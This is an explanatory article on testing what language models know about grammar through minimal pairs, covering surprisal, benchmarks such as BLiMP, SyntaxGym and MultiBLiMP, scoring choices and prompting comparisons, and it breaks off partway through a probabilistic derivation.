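# Minimal pairs and causal interventions as ways to find out what a language model has learned

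## What language models are trained to do, and what a minimal pair is

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to sequences of words. Most current models are large neural networks that developers train on enormous collections of text without giving them any rules of grammar. The models still make few grammatical mistakes. It is hard to tell from this what they have learned, because a system that had picked up only shallow statistical patterns might also write fluently, as Millière points out in *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024).

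Researchers therefore test models on sentences they choose or write for the purpose. The most common test uses a minimal pair, which is two sentences that differ in one controlled respect, usually so that one is grammatical and the other is not. If a model gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability across many such pairs, its training has probably made it sensitive to the difference. Researchers also use paired sentences in a second method, causal intervention, in which they change the model's internal state while it runs and measure the effect on its predictions.

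### Predicting the next token

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A common word is usually a single token, but GPT-3, a model OpenAI released in 2020, splits "linguistics" into "ling", "u" and "istics". Given the tokens so far, a language model gives each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next.

At the start of training these predictions are no better than chance. The training program feeds the network a stretch of text, compares each prediction with the token that actually comes next, and adjusts the network's parameters slightly, in the direction that would have made the error smaller. Then it does the same with another stretch of text, over and over. The usual measure of error is the cross-entropy loss:

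$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log_2 P(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

Here $x_i$ is the token that really occurs at position $i$, and $N$ is the number of tokens. Each term depends only on the probability that the model gave to the right answer. (Training software normally uses natural logarithms, which changes the unit and nothing else.)

Psycholinguists call the quantity inside the sum surprisal. A word's surprisal is the negative logarithm of its probability in context. Wilcox, Gauthier and colleagues, in *Learning Syntactic Structures from String Input*, measure it in bits, so a word with probability 1/2 has a surprisal of one bit, a word with probability 1/4 has two, and a word that is certain has zero. The loss is therefore the average surprisal per token, and training aims to lower it.

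Some models, such as BERT, which Google released in 2018, are instead given text with some tokens hidden and learn to predict them from the words on both sides. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) contrasts this with GPT-style models, which predict each token from the earlier ones only. The clearest name for GPT-style models is "left-to-right models", but many papers call them "causal language models", a term unrelated to causal interventions.

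With a left-to-right model, the probability of a whole sentence follows directly from the token probabilities, because they multiply:

$$P(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}P(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the surprisal of a sentence is the sum of the surprisals of its tokens. A masked model such as BERT does not produce these left-to-right probabilities, so scoring a sentence with it requires a workaround.

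Nothing in the loss refers to grammar. Training pushes a model towards grammatical knowledge only where that knowledge improves prediction, and the push can be weak. Suppose a model ignores sentence structure and, at one verb in a thousand tokens of text, gives the correct form a probability of 0.02 where a better model would give it 0.08. This adds two bits to the loss at that verb, but only 0.002 bits to the average loss over the thousand tokens.

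A model can usually predict whether a verb in real text will be singular or plural without seeing the words that reveal sentence structure. In *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies*, Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016) trained a network to make this prediction from only the common nouns that came before the verb. It was wrong only 4.2% of the time on sentences from Wikipedia.

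A model can therefore predict text well overall but handle grammar poorly, so researchers who want to know whether it has learned subject-verb agreement have to test that directly. Marvin and Linzen (2018), in *Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models*, cite a comparison by Ke Tran and colleagues between an LSTM (a recurrent network, the standard design of the time) and a network built on attention alone, like the Transformers that have since replaced LSTMs. The attention network had slightly better perplexity (the exponential of the cross-entropy loss) but made three times as many errors on difficult cases of agreement.

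### The minimal pair

Here is such a test. Linguists put an asterisk before an ungrammatical sentence.

- The author near the senators is good.
- \*The author near the senators are good.

Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024) use this example in *CausalGym*, a benchmark they adapted from SyntaxGym, an earlier collection of grammar tests. The verb has to agree with "author", the head of the subject. "Senators" is closer to the verb but plural, which makes it what psycholinguists call an attractor. A model that matched the verb to the nearest noun would favour the second sentence.

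The two sentences share their first five words, so those factors cancel when one compares the two probabilities. Writing $c$ for the shared opening:

$$\frac{P(c\ \text{is good})}{P(c\ \text{are good})}=\frac{P(\text{is}\mid c)}{P(\text{are}\mid c)}\times\frac{P(\text{good}\mid c\ \text{is})}{P(\text{good}\mid c\ \text{are})}$$

If a model gives "is" a probability of 0.08 and "are" 0.02, and "good" is equally likely after either, then the grammatical sentence is four times as probable, a difference of two bits. The rarity of "senators" doesn't affect the ratio, because both sentences contain the word in the same place.

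In *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025) define a minimal pair more strictly. The ungrammatical sentence must be a recognisable attempt to convey the same message as the grammatical one, and it must contain exactly one error. They illustrate this with the eight strings made by choosing "The" or "A", "moon" or "moons", and "emerge" or "emerges". Pairing each of the three grammatical strings with each of the five ungrammatical ones gives fifteen pairs, of which only seven are minimal. "The moon emerges" and "\*A moons emerge" are not a minimal pair because they differ in all three words.

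A single pair shows very little. A model that always favoured "is" would pass the senators example without any knowledge of agreement, and a preference for singular verbs would be right more often than not, since 68% of the subjects in the Wikipedia sentences of Linzen and colleagues were singular. Marvin and Linzen guard against this by including all four combinations of singular and plural for the subject and the intervening noun. Wilcox and colleagues likewise draw conclusions only from whole sets, typically 20 to 40 items that share a structure and vary in vocabulary. A model that assigned probabilities at random would get about half of the comparisons right.

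Studies that intervene on a model's internal state need a different kind of pair, in which both members are grammatical. Arora and colleagues recast the same example as "The author near the senators", which calls for "is", and "The authors near the senators", which calls for "are". Only the subject now differs, and the researcher checks whether the predicted verb changes to match it.

### Grammatical, acceptable, probable

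Linguists distinguish grammaticality from acceptability, and both differ from probability. A sentence is grammatical if it follows the rules of the language, and acceptable to the degree that speakers find it natural. In *Grammaticality, Acceptability, and Probability*, Lau, Clark and Lappin (2016) treat grammaticality as a theoretical property that nobody can observe directly, with speakers' acceptability judgements as the main evidence for it.

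The evidence is imperfect, because plausibility and ease of processing also affect the judgements. "The painting that the artist who lived long ago painted deteriorated" follows the rules of English, but most readers will stumble over it. Conversely, people sometimes accept a wrong verb when an attractor comes before it, so a large enough group of speakers would not all agree even on the senators pair.

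The classic argument for keeping probability separate comes from Chomsky (1957), in *Syntactic Structures*. He compared two strings:

- Colorless green ideas sleep furiously.
- \*Furiously sleep ideas green colorless.

Both are nonsense, and in 1957 it was fair to assume that neither had ever been said or written in English. Chomsky argued that any statistical model would therefore have to reject both on the same grounds. Yet English speakers recognise the first as grammatical. They read it with normal sentence intonation and remember it more easily, whereas they read the second as a list of unrelated words. Chomsky also gave a shorter example. A speaker may never have encountered either "whale" or "of" after "I saw a fragile", but knows at once that only "whale" can follow.

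Part of this argument has failed. A statistical model does not have to treat all unseen strings alike, because it can generalise from words that behave similarly. In 2000 Fernando Pereira fitted a simple statistical model to newspaper text and found that it gave the grammatical string about 200,000 times the probability of the scrambled one. Chomsky's broader claim holds up much better. He claimed that if word strings were ranked by probability, grammatical and ungrammatical ones would be scattered throughout the list.

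Lau and colleagues explain why a sentence's probability doesn't directly measure its acceptability. "I saw a cat" and "I saw a yak" are about equally acceptable, but the second is much less probable because "yak" is a rare word. Each additional token also multiplies the sentence's probability by a number below one, so a short unacceptable sentence can easily be more probable than a long acceptable one.

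Counting every sentence above some probability cut-off as grammatical doesn't solve this problem either. The probabilities of all sentences add up to one, so at most $1/\varepsilon$ sentences can have a probability above $\varepsilon$. With a cut-off of 0.01, English would have at most a hundred grammatical sentences. A lower cut-off would allow more, but still only a finite number, and English has infinitely many.

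A minimal pair avoids the difficulty by holding length and vocabulary nearly constant, so the two sentences have much the same reasons for being rare. However, the result only ranks the sentences against each other and can't be used to judge either one alone.

### In what sense the method is unsupervised

Papers often describe minimal-pair testing as unsupervised, since the model never receives a label marking a sentence as good or bad. Its training needs no human annotation because the text itself supplies the right answer at every position. The test adds no further training. The researcher just runs the trained model on both sentences and reads off the probabilities.

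The test still depends on human judgement. A researcher chooses the construction, writes the sentences and decides which one in each pair is correct. These decisions don't change the model, but they do affect its score, so if the researcher is wrong about English, the score will be wrong too.

The main alternative in 2018 was to train a classifier. In *Neural Network Acceptability Judgments*, Warstadt, Singh and Bowman (2018) collected 10,657 example sentences from linguistics textbooks and articles, each labeled acceptable or unacceptable, nearly always by the original author. They called the collection the Corpus of Linguistic Acceptability (CoLA). They trained classifiers on 8,551 of the sentences and tested them on the rest. Such a classifier gives a yes-or-no answer for a single sentence, and most theories of grammar make their predictions in the same form. The labels are somewhat noisy.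 Five doctoral students in linguistics agreed with them 86.1% of the time on average.

A good result is hard to interpret. Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues (2019) point out in *BLiMP* that after such training we cannot separate what the language model already knew from what the classifier learned from the labels. Several thousand labelled sentences are enough to teach a classifier something about English. Comparing probabilities avoids this problem, provided the pairs control for length and word choice.

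Hu and colleagues argue that asking a model whether a sentence is grammatical tests more than its grammar, because the model must also know what "grammatical" means and be able to answer questions. A model trained on text without that word would fail however well it knew the language. The choice of method seems to affect results in practice. Millière describes a study in which GPT-3 models, when asked directly, were unreliable and tended to answer yes. A later study tested language models on the same sentences arranged in minimal pairs, and the models scored at or near the maximum on most of the constructions.

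### Early results, 2016 to 2018

Linzen and colleagues started this line of work with subject-verb agreement. They gave an LSTM the beginning of a sentence from Wikipedia, such as "The keys to the cabinet", and checked whether it gave "are" a higher probability than "is". They also trained networks of the same type with explicit grammatical labels. One trained to predict the number of the verb made errors 0.83% of the time, compared with 6.78% for the network trained only to predict words. A far larger language model from Google chose the wrong form 28.5% of the time when a single attractor (a noun of the opposite number, like "cabinet") came between the subject and the verb. They concluded that word prediction alone was not a sufficient training signal for learning dependencies of this kind.

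That conclusion did not last. By 2019 Yoav Goldberg, one of the three, had found BERT nearly perfect on the same task, even with several attractors, as Millière recounts. (BERT can also use the words after the verb, so the comparison is not quite like for like.)

In 2018, Marvin and Linzen extended the method beyond agreement to reflexive pronouns such as "himself" and negative polarity items, words like "ever" that normally need a negation. They generated about 350,000 pairs from templates, which let them control the vocabulary and include many examples of rare constructions. Negative polarity items required a different measurement because in "No students have ever lived here" and "\*Most students have ever lived here", the differing word comes first and "ever" appears in both. Marvin and Linzen therefore compared the probabilities of complete sentences. Their LSTM chose correctly in 94%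 of the simplest agreement pairs, but in only 57% of those with a prepositional phrase between subject and verb, as in the senators example, where people scored 85%. Large benchmarks followed, of which BLiMP is the best known, and in 2026 Bazin and colleagues still described minimal pairs as the most common way to evaluate a model's syntax.

A model's preference for the right sentence doesn't show how the model arrived at it. Linzen and colleagues had already found a unit in their number-prediction network whose activity tracked whether the subject was singular or plural, at least over short distances, but their plots could not show whether the network relied on that unit. Research on what language models know about grammar has since focused on three questions. Does the model give the right sentence the higher probability? Can a researcher read the grammatical distinction from the model's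 activations, the vectors of numbers it computes at each layer and token position? If so, does the model use that distinction when it predicts the next word?

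## How a model's preference between two sentences is measured

To score a model's preferences, researchers build a large set of minimal pairs, run the model on both sentences in each pair, and measure how often it gives the grammatical one the higher probability. Some seemingly minor choices in this procedure change the score by ten percentage points.

### Building the pairs

The standard set for English is BLiMP, the Benchmark of Linguistic Minimal Pairs. Warstadt and colleagues built it from 67 sets of 1,000 pairs, with each set testing one contrast, and grouped the sets into 12 grammatical phenomena. Linguists wrote the templates, and a program filled the slots from a vocabulary of over 3,000 words and phrases. Each vocabulary entry has grammatical and semantic labels, so the program can choose a verb that suits its subject and object. The two sentences in a pair contain the same number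 of entries and differ in at most one of them. In some sets, only the order differs.

Here are six of the phenomena, with the accuracy of GPT-2 (the best of the four models tested in 2019) and of individual people. An island is a structure from which a phrase cannot normally move to the front of the sentence.

| Phenomenon | Acceptable | Unacceptable | GPT-2 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflexive agreement | Many girls insulted themselves. | Many girls insulted herself. | 99.6% | 97.5% |
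| Subject-verb agreement | These casseroles disgust Kayla. | These casseroles disgusts Kayla. | 89.0% | 90.9% |
| Filler-gap | Brett knew what many waiters find. | Brett knew that many waiters find. | 81.3% | 86.9% |
| Argument structure | Rose wasn't disturbing Mark. | Rose wasn't boasting Mark. | 78.3% | 90.0% |
| Quantifiers | No boy knew fewer than six guys. | No boy knew at most six guys. | 71.3% | 86.6% |
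| Islands | Which bikes is John fixing? | Which is John fixing bikes? | 70.6% | 84.9% |

To check the labels, Warstadt and colleagues had 20 people judge five pairs from every set. The majority chose the intended sentence in 96.4% of the pairs, while individuals chose it 88.6% of the time. The human scores in the table are the individual ones.

Templates produce some strange English. *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023) criticises BLiMP for low structural diversity and implausible meanings. Warstadt and colleagues had already argued that both members of a pair are equally implausible, so the implausibility can't explain a model's preference between them. That argument works for "Sam ran around some glaciers" but is less convincing for "All convertibles weren't there existing", which BLiMP counts as the acceptable member of its pair. Ide, Nishida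 and colleagues point out in *How to Make the Most of LLMs' Grammatical Knowledge for Acceptability Judgments* (2024) that it is hard to say what situation this sentence describes.

Other benchmarks start from real text. *MultiBLiMP 1.0* (Jumelet, Weissweiler and colleagues, 2025) took sentences in 101 languages from a collection of parsed texts, located the subject and verb, and swapped the verb for a form with the wrong number, person or gender. The altered sentence may still be grammatical, however. In Turkish, a plural subject can take a plural or singular verb, and the singular is more common, so a model that favoured the singular would be marked wrong for preferring a grammatical sentence. The program therefore first counts how often subjects and verbs match in real text. When the subject comes first, plural subjects take plural verbs 98.9% of the time in Dutch but only 16.1% in Turkish.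 The program discards any such combination whose rate is clearly below 90%.

### From token probabilities to an accuracy

Take the casseroles pair, and suppose that each word is a single token. With invented probabilities, the surprisals might look like this:

| Token | Probability | Bits | Probability in the ungrammatical sentence | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| These | 1/512 | 9 | 1/512 | 9 |
| casseroles | 1/8,192 | 13 | 1/8,192 | 13 |
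| disgust / disgusts | 1/2,048 | 11 | 1/8,192 | 13 |
| Kayla | 1/4,096 | 12 | 1/2,048 | 11 |
| full stop | 1/4 | 2 | 1/4 | 2 |
| Total | | 47 | | 48 |

The grammatical sentence has one bit less surprisal, which makes it twice as probable, and the model passes the pair. Its accuracy on a set of pairs $D$ is the share it passes:

$$\text{accuracy}=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(s^+,\,s^-)\in D}\mathbf{1}\left[P(s^+)>P(s^-)\right]$$

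Here $s^+$ is the grammatical sentence and $s^-$ the ungrammatical one, and the bracket equals 1 if the inequality holds and 0 if it doesn't. A preference of one bit counts as much as a preference of twenty. Jumelet and colleagues therefore also report the average of $\ln P(s^+)-\ln P(s^-)$, which reflects the size of the preference.

A model that guessed on a set of 1,000 pairs would usually score within about three percentage points of 50%, so a score of 52% on one BLiMP set is not evidence of knowledge.

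### Whole sentence or critical word

In the table above, the model favours the right verb by two bits, but "Kayla" reduces that lead to one. If "Kayla" had added only 9 bits after "disgusts", the ungrammatical total would have been 46 and the model would have failed the pair despite favouring the right verb. A model can also pass a pair despite favouring the wrong verb. In Warstadt and colleagues' example, "The cats are numerous", this can happen if "numerous" is far more likely after "are" than after "is".

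Scoring only the critical word avoids both problems. If the two sentences begin alike, as in "The cat eats mice" and "\*The cat eat mice", the researcher compares the probabilities of the two verbs after the shared beginning. If the beginnings differ, as in "The cat eats" and "\*The cats eats", the researcher compares the probability of the same word, "eats", after each. Using the same word also prevents its overall frequency from affecting the comparison.

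Warstadt and colleagues tried these methods on the parts of BLiMP that allow it. The averages were similar, but some individual results differed. With whole-sentence scoring, Transformer-XL, another of their four models, did much worse on both kinds of grammatical agreement, while GPT-2 did better on binding (the rules for what a pronoun can refer to).

Critical-word scoring fails when a left-to-right model has to score the word before it sees the context that determines it. In Georgian, the case of a noun depends on the tense of the verb, and the verb often comes last. Gallagher and Heyer (2026), in *Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models on Georgian Case Alignment*, therefore scored left-to-right models on whole sentences only, but scored masked models both ways. For subjects of present- and future-tense transitive verbs, a BERT model trained only on Georgian chose the right case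 100% of the time with critical-word scoring and 54% with whole-sentence scoring. Each item offered three cases, so chance was 33%. They computed the sentence scores token by token from left to right, which masked models don't learn to do, so the lower figure probably understates what the model has learned.

The usual workaround for masked models is to hide each word in turn, read off the probability of the true word given all the others, and add up the logarithms:

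$$\text{score}(s)=\sum_{i}\log P(w_i\mid \text{all the other words of } s)$$

The result isn't the logarithm of a sentence probability, because the terms don't come from a single chain of predictions. It also counts some errors twice. When the program hides "disgusts" and then "casseroles", each word is improbable given the other. Words of several tokens also need care, because hiding only one piece of a long word leaves the other pieces visible, which makes the hidden piece much easier to predict.

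### Unequal numbers of tokens

The two sentences in a BLiMP pair match in vocabulary entries, but a tokeniser may split one form of a verb and leave the other whole. *Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias* (2025) reports that models reliably give the same string of characters a lower log-probability when the tokeniser represents it as two pieces instead of one. A model can therefore fail a pair just because the correct form has more pieces. Jumelet and colleagues found that, across the languages they tested, the model's margin in favour of the correct form shrank as the number of extra pieces in that form increased.

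An obvious remedy is to divide the log-probability by the number of tokens, as *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), a broad comparison of language models, does for BLiMP. Ide and colleagues tested this score, which they call MeanLP, and a gentler correction called PenLP. With $|s|$ as the number of tokens in the sentence:

$$\text{MeanLP}(s)=\frac{\log P(s)}{|s|}\qquad \text{PenLP}(s)=\frac{\log P(s)}{\left(\frac{5+|s|}{5+1}\right)^{0.8}}$$

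Suppose the grammatical sentence has 10 tokens and 40 bits of surprisal, and the ungrammatical one has 12 tokens and 45 bits. The grammatical sentence is 32 times as probable, but it averages 4 bits per token against 3.75, so the ungrammatical sentence scores better on MeanLP. The grammatical sentence scores slightly better on PenLP, at 19.2 against 19.6. Averaging usually favors sentences whose words are split into more tokens, because the last piece of a word is often close to certain given the earlier pieces, and such predictable tokens lower the average.

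In the experiments of Ide and colleagues, MeanLP reduced accuracy for every model, by two to three points in English and by nine to eleven in Chinese. PenLP also did slightly worse than the raw log-probability. (Scores that correct for word frequency, such as SLOR, need word counts from the training text, which developers seldom publish.)

Dividing a sentence's log-probability by its number of bytes instead of tokens makes the score independent of the tokeniser. *TatBLiMP* (Saetov and Gaynullin, 2026) uses this as its main measure for Tatar, a Turkic language with about five million speakers. The correction lowered the accuracy of Qwen3-32B, a large multilingual model, from 81.1% to 70.8%, while models trained specifically on Tatar lost only two to four points. Saetov and Gaynullin take agreement between raw and corrected scores as a sign of real grammatical knowledge. However, dividing by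 length favours the longer sentence, and some of the errors in the test sentences add length, such as a plural ending after a numeral, so part of the drop may come from the correction. For minimal pairs, the raw log-probability seems the better default, with a separate check on pairs whose token counts differ.

### Four sentences instead of two

If a test has equal numbers of singular and plural subjects, a model that always favours one verb form still scores 50%, the same as guessing. The tests in SyntaxGym are stricter. In *A Systematic Assessment of Syntactic Generalization in Neural Language Models*, Hu, Gauthier and colleagues (2020) assembled 34 test suites, typically with 20 to 30 items each, and most items have four versions. The model gets credit for an item only if several inequalities all hold, and these compare surprisal at a critical region rather than over the whole sentence.

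In Arora and colleagues' description of the agreement test, a model must give "is" a higher probability than "are" after "author", and "are" a higher probability than "is" after "authors". *On the Predictive Power of Neural Language Models for Human Real-Time Comprehension* (2020) notes that a model can't score high under this rule through a general preference for plural verbs. A model that always preferred them would score zero, because it would fail one of the two comparisons every time. Random guessing would pass both comparisons a quarter of the time, and chance over all the suites is about 25%.

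The same design can test effects that don't involve errors. "The child kicked in the chaos found her way back home" is grammatical, but readers stumble at "found" because they have taken "kicked" as the main verb. Replacing "kicked" with "forgotten", which can't be a main verb there, should make "found" less surprising. Adding "who was" before "kicked" should have the same effect. The switch to "forgotten" should help less when "who was" is already present. Hu and colleagues require a model to show all three effects.

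Four versions are especially useful for filler-gap dependencies, in which a fronted word like "what" (the filler) belongs with an empty position later in the sentence (the gap). Wilcox, Levy and colleagues (2018), in *What do RNN Language Models Learn about Filler-Gap Dependencies?*, cross the presence of a filler with the presence of a gap. They measure surprisal after the gap, or after the noun phrase that fills it, so that the words are identical in all four versions. Again the surprisals here are invented:

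| Sentence | Surprisal of "at sunrise" |
|---|---|
| I know that the lion devoured a gazelle at sunrise. | 10 bits |
| \*I know what the lion devoured a gazelle at sunrise. | 11.5 bits |
| \*I know that the lion devoured \_\_ at sunrise. | 15 bits |
| I know what the lion devoured \_\_ at sunrise. | 12.5 bits |

If the model has learned the dependency, "what" should raise surprisal when there is no gap and lower it when there is one. The wh-licensing interaction combines the two effects:

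$$\big[S(\text{what, no gap})-S(\text{that, no gap})\big]-\big[S(\text{what, gap})-S(\text{that, gap})\big]$$

With these numbers it is $(11.5-10)-(12.5-15)=4$ bits, which *What Syntactic Structures block Dependencies in RNN Language Models?* (2019) reports as roughly the typical value for simple clauses of this kind. A value of zero means the model treats filler and gap as unrelated. Wilcox and colleagues found clearly positive values in two LSTMs, whether the gap was a subject, an object or the object of a preposition. A model that used only five-word sequences scored exactly zero.

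Researchers also use the interaction to test islands. If a model has learned that a gap can't occur in some structure, "what" should not make a gap there more likely, and the interaction should fall towards zero. Warstadt and colleagues themselves recommend this kind of design over BLiMP's single pairs for a full assessment of islands.

The four bits could all come from the sentences with a gap if the model had learned that gaps need fillers but not that fillers need gaps. A single number would not show this failure, so *Hierarchical Representation in Neural Language Models* (2019) reports the two bracketed differences separately.

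### Parasitic gaps

This choice of measure became part of a dispute over what GPT-2 has learned. The sentences at issue contain a parasitic gap, which is acceptable only because another gap shares its filler: "The investigators know who the story about \_\_ is likely to damage \_\_ severely." The parasitic gap is the one inside the subject, after "about."

Lan, Chemla and Katzir reported in 2024 that language models do poorly on such sentences. They compared a version with an object gap, "I know who Bob's talking to is about to bother soon", with one where "you" fills the gap. GPT-2 gave "soon" a surprisal of 22.98 bits and "you" only 4.14, an advantage of 18.84 bits for the wrong sentence. But "soon" would be surprising there anyway. In the matching sentences with "that" instead of "who", the advantage of "you" was 17.57 bits. Lan and colleagues therefore also used a difference in differences,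 which requires the gapped version to do better, relative to the filled one, after "who" than after "that". In this example it does 1.27 bits worse, so GPT-2 fails on both measures.

Pistotti, Brown and Witbrock (2025), in *Exploring Gaps in the APS*, object that the comparison involves different words, and that the gap in the subject comes and goes along with the filler. They wrote new items with the help of another language model, kept 33 of them, and changed only "who" to "that" while holding the gaps fixed. These are the average effects of "who" on GPT-2's surprisal:

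| Gaps in the sentence | Effect of "who" |
|---|---|
| In the subject and the object | −2.61 bits |
| In the object only | −3.50 bits |
| In the subject only | +1.32 bits |
| None | +4.22 bits |

"Who" makes an object gap less surprising to GPT-2 and a filled object position more surprising. Pistotti and colleagues conclude that GPT-2 has robust knowledge of how fillers license gaps, even in these complex sentences.

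The test sentences seem to matter at least as much as the measure. GPT-2 passed the old difference-in-differences test 87.9% of the time on the new items, compared with 68.8% on the original ones. That test uses the same subtraction as the wh-licensing interaction in a different order, so the improvements are in reporting the parts separately and keeping the other gap constant.

It is also doubtful that the effects show knowledge of parasitic gaps in particular, because a model that had learned only that "who" needs a gap somewhere could produce most of them. The most informative sentences have a gap only in the subject. In these, "who" still raises surprisal at the filled object, but by much less than in sentences with no gap, which suggests that GPT-2 partly accepts the subject gap as sufficient.

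### Asking the model in words

A researcher can ask the model which sentence is better instead of reading probabilities. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, compared the two approaches on six models, three from Google's Flan-T5 family and three from OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. For "Every child has studied" and "\*Every child have studied", they compared the probabilities of the two sentences. They also asked the model about each sentence separately, with "Yes" or "No" as the answer, and then showed it both together and asked for "1" or "2".

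Direct measurement nearly always gave the best results. Models that performed above chance did better when given both sentences than when given one at a time. The less a task resembled ordinary word prediction, the more weakly the answers correlated with the direct measurements. Hu and Levy concluded that a wrong answer to such a question doesn't show that the model lacks the grammatical generalisation. They tried only three wordings and gave no worked examples in the prompt.

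Their yes-or-no test was harder than a minimal pair because the model had to favour "Yes" for the good sentence and "No" for the bad one. A model biased towards "Yes" did badly even if it gave "Yes" a lower probability for the bad sentence. Ide and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing the probability of "Yes" between the two sentences. This was one of nine methods they tested on BLiMP and on CLiMP, a similar benchmark for Chinese, with six models in each language. In another method, called in-template scoring, they placed each sentence after the words "The following sentence is grammatically acceptable" and compared the probabilities of the complete texts.

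| Method | Llama-3, English | Llama-3-Instruct, English | Qwen2, English | Qwen2, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence log-probability | 79.6% | 77.1% | 80.4% | 85.4% |
| Log-probability per token | 77.1% | 74.8% | 77.7% | 74.5% |
| In-template log-probability | 84.4% | 83.5% | 83.9% | 87.9% |
| Asking for A or B | 77.4% | 81.9% | 80.8% | 77.3% |
| Comparing "Yes" probabilities | 73.6% | 88.9% | 89.0% | 87.2% |

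In-template scoring beat the plain log-probability for every model in both languages, and it was the best method for every model in Chinese. In English, comparing "Yes" probabilities was best for five of the six models, and this method was also the least sensitive to unequal token counts. A majority vote over several runs of both methods raised Qwen2's English score to 90.2%. Ide and colleagues report that this is 1.6 points above the majority vote of 20 people, but the 88.6% they cite is BLiMP's figure for individuals, and the majority vote scored 96.4%.

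All the methods had trouble with pairs that contain the same words in a different order, such as "What reports did Rose hate and James find?" and "\*What did Rose hate reports and James find?" The two best methods averaged 71.6% on these and 87.9% on the rest.

These results weaken the general case against prompting, but they give little reason to trust the answer a model writes. The prompting method that worked still compares probabilities across a minimal pair, and asking the model to choose A or B did much worse in most cases. The plain log-probability from a model without chat training is still the more direct measure of what word prediction alone has taught a model, because it doesn't depend on what the model has learned about the word "grammatical".

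### Which models researchers can test

Scoring a whole sentence requires the probability of every token in a text the researcher supplies. Comparing "Yes" probabilities requires only the probabilities of two possible answers. A commercial service may provide neither. Hu and Levy left out ChatGPT and GPT-4 because OpenAI's interface gave no token probabilities for its chat models. In 2023, OpenAI also stopped providing the probabilities of arbitrary tokens for gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct.

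Anyone who has a model's weights can compute all these scores. Ide and colleagues used publicly downloadable models, as did Jumelet and colleagues, and Saetov and Gaynullin did the same for the large multilingual models in their Tatar study. Their results therefore describe open-weight models and may not hold for the strongest commercial ones.

### Scores in 2025 and 2026

*The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) reviews 337 articles on syntax in Transformer models, published up to July 2025. The BLiMP scores in the review average 72%. That average is a poor guide to current models because the literature includes many small and old models, and 58% of all the review's results concern BERT and its variants. The best model for each phenomenon matched or exceeded individual people in 7 of 11 categories. Median accuracy was above 85% for every kind of agreement,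 but below 75% for islands, quantifiers, binding, argument structure and negative polarity items.

Bigger models haven't raised BLiMP scores as much as one might expect. GPT-2 scored 81.5% in 2019. In 2024, Ide and colleagues used the same whole-sentence method on Llama-3, which has about 90 times as many parameters, and it scored 79.6%. They ran Llama-3 in compressed form, so the comparison isn't exact.

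MultiBLiMP contains 128,321 pairs that all test agreement between subjects and verbs or participles in real sentences. Jumelet and colleagues ran 42 models on it. The largest Llama 3 model scored 99.0% in English and averaged 90.2% over all 101 languages, the same average as Google's Gemma 3. On the least common 60% of the languages, Llama 3 averaged 81.1% and Gemma 3 averaged 78.3%.

Larger models did better, but Jumelet and colleagues found that chat training lowered accuracy by about 3.3 points after they controlled for size and model family. Small models trained on a single language did surprisingly well. In the 70 languages for which they exist, they averaged 93.8%, compared with 92.6% for the largest Llama 3 model and 93.2% for Gemma 3.

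The Tatar results from 2026 follow the same pattern. Two small models trained only on Tatar scored about 97% by raw log-probability. Gemma 4, with 31 billion parameters, scored 92.4%, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored only 80.3%. On the Tatar island pairs, which test where a question word can stand relative to a participial clause, Qwen3-32B scored 51.2%, which is at chance.

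## Why a probability difference can reveal grammar

A BLiMP score counts as evidence about grammar only if grammatical errors make sentences less probable. We would expect them to, since most of what people write is grammatical. But rare words, extra length and odd meanings also make sentences less probable, and researchers disagree about what the scores mean.

Much of the disagreement comes from confusing two claims. The first is that a grammatical error lowers a sentence's probability when everything else stays the same. The second is that a drop in probability identifies a grammatical error. Minimal-pair tests rely on the first claim, while the critics' best evidence concerns the second.

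### Messages and errors

Hu and colleagues give the fullest argument for the first claim. They start from how text comes about. A writer has a message, which is whatever the sentence is meant to convey, and puts it into words, usually grammatically but occasionally with an error. Several messages could lead to the same string, so the probability of a string $s$ is a sum over all of them:

$$P(s)=\sum_{m}P(m)\,\big[P(\text{correct}\mid m)\,P(s\mid m,\text{correct})+P(\text{error}\mid m)\,P(s\mid m,\text{error})\big]$$

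This account describes the text a model learns from. Hu and colleagues assume that a model trained on enough text gives strings roughly the same probabilities as they have in this account. Their argument doesn't depend on how the model computes those probabilities.

To simplify the sum, they assume that each message has exactly one grammatical wording and that each grammatical string expresses exactly one message. Real languages have paraphrases and ambiguous sentences, so they redefine "message" to fit the assumption. They count the choice of wording as part of the message, so "Sam gave presents to the children" and "Sam gave the children presents" are different messages, and they treat all the meanings of an ambiguous string as a single message.

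They then assume that errors are rare and that the error rate, $\varepsilon$, is about the same for every message. For a grammatical string $s$ with message $m$, this gives:

$$P(s)\approx(1-\varepsilon)\,P(m)+\text{the probability of producing } s \text{ by mistake}$$

Someone could produce "The moon emerges" by mistake when trying to write "The moons emerge". Such accidents add little unless $s$ closely resembles sentences with far more probable messages, and Hu and colleagues assume that it doesn't. Since $1-\varepsilon$ is close to one, what remains is:

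$$\log P(s)\approx\log P(m)$$

The ungrammatical partner, $s'$, can only arise through an error. At each step there are $K$ possible errors, and each additional error multiplies the probability by about $\varepsilon/K$. Strings several errors away from a message's correct wording therefore get very little probability from it. Hu and colleagues assume that distant messages aren't probable enough to make up for this, so they keep only the messages whose correct wording is one error away from $s'$. If $P(\mathcal{M}_1)$ is the total probability of those messages, then:

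$$P(s')\approx\frac{\varepsilon}{K}\,P(\mathcal{M}_1)=\varepsilon\,A\,P(m),\qquad\text{where } A=\frac{P(\mathcal{M}_1)}{K\,P(m)}$$

$$\log P(s')\approx\log P(m)+\log\varepsilon+\log A$$

$A$ depends on how probable the neighbouring messages are compared with the intended one. The last assumption is that it doesn't vary much between minimal pairs. Subtracting one log-probability from the other removes the message:

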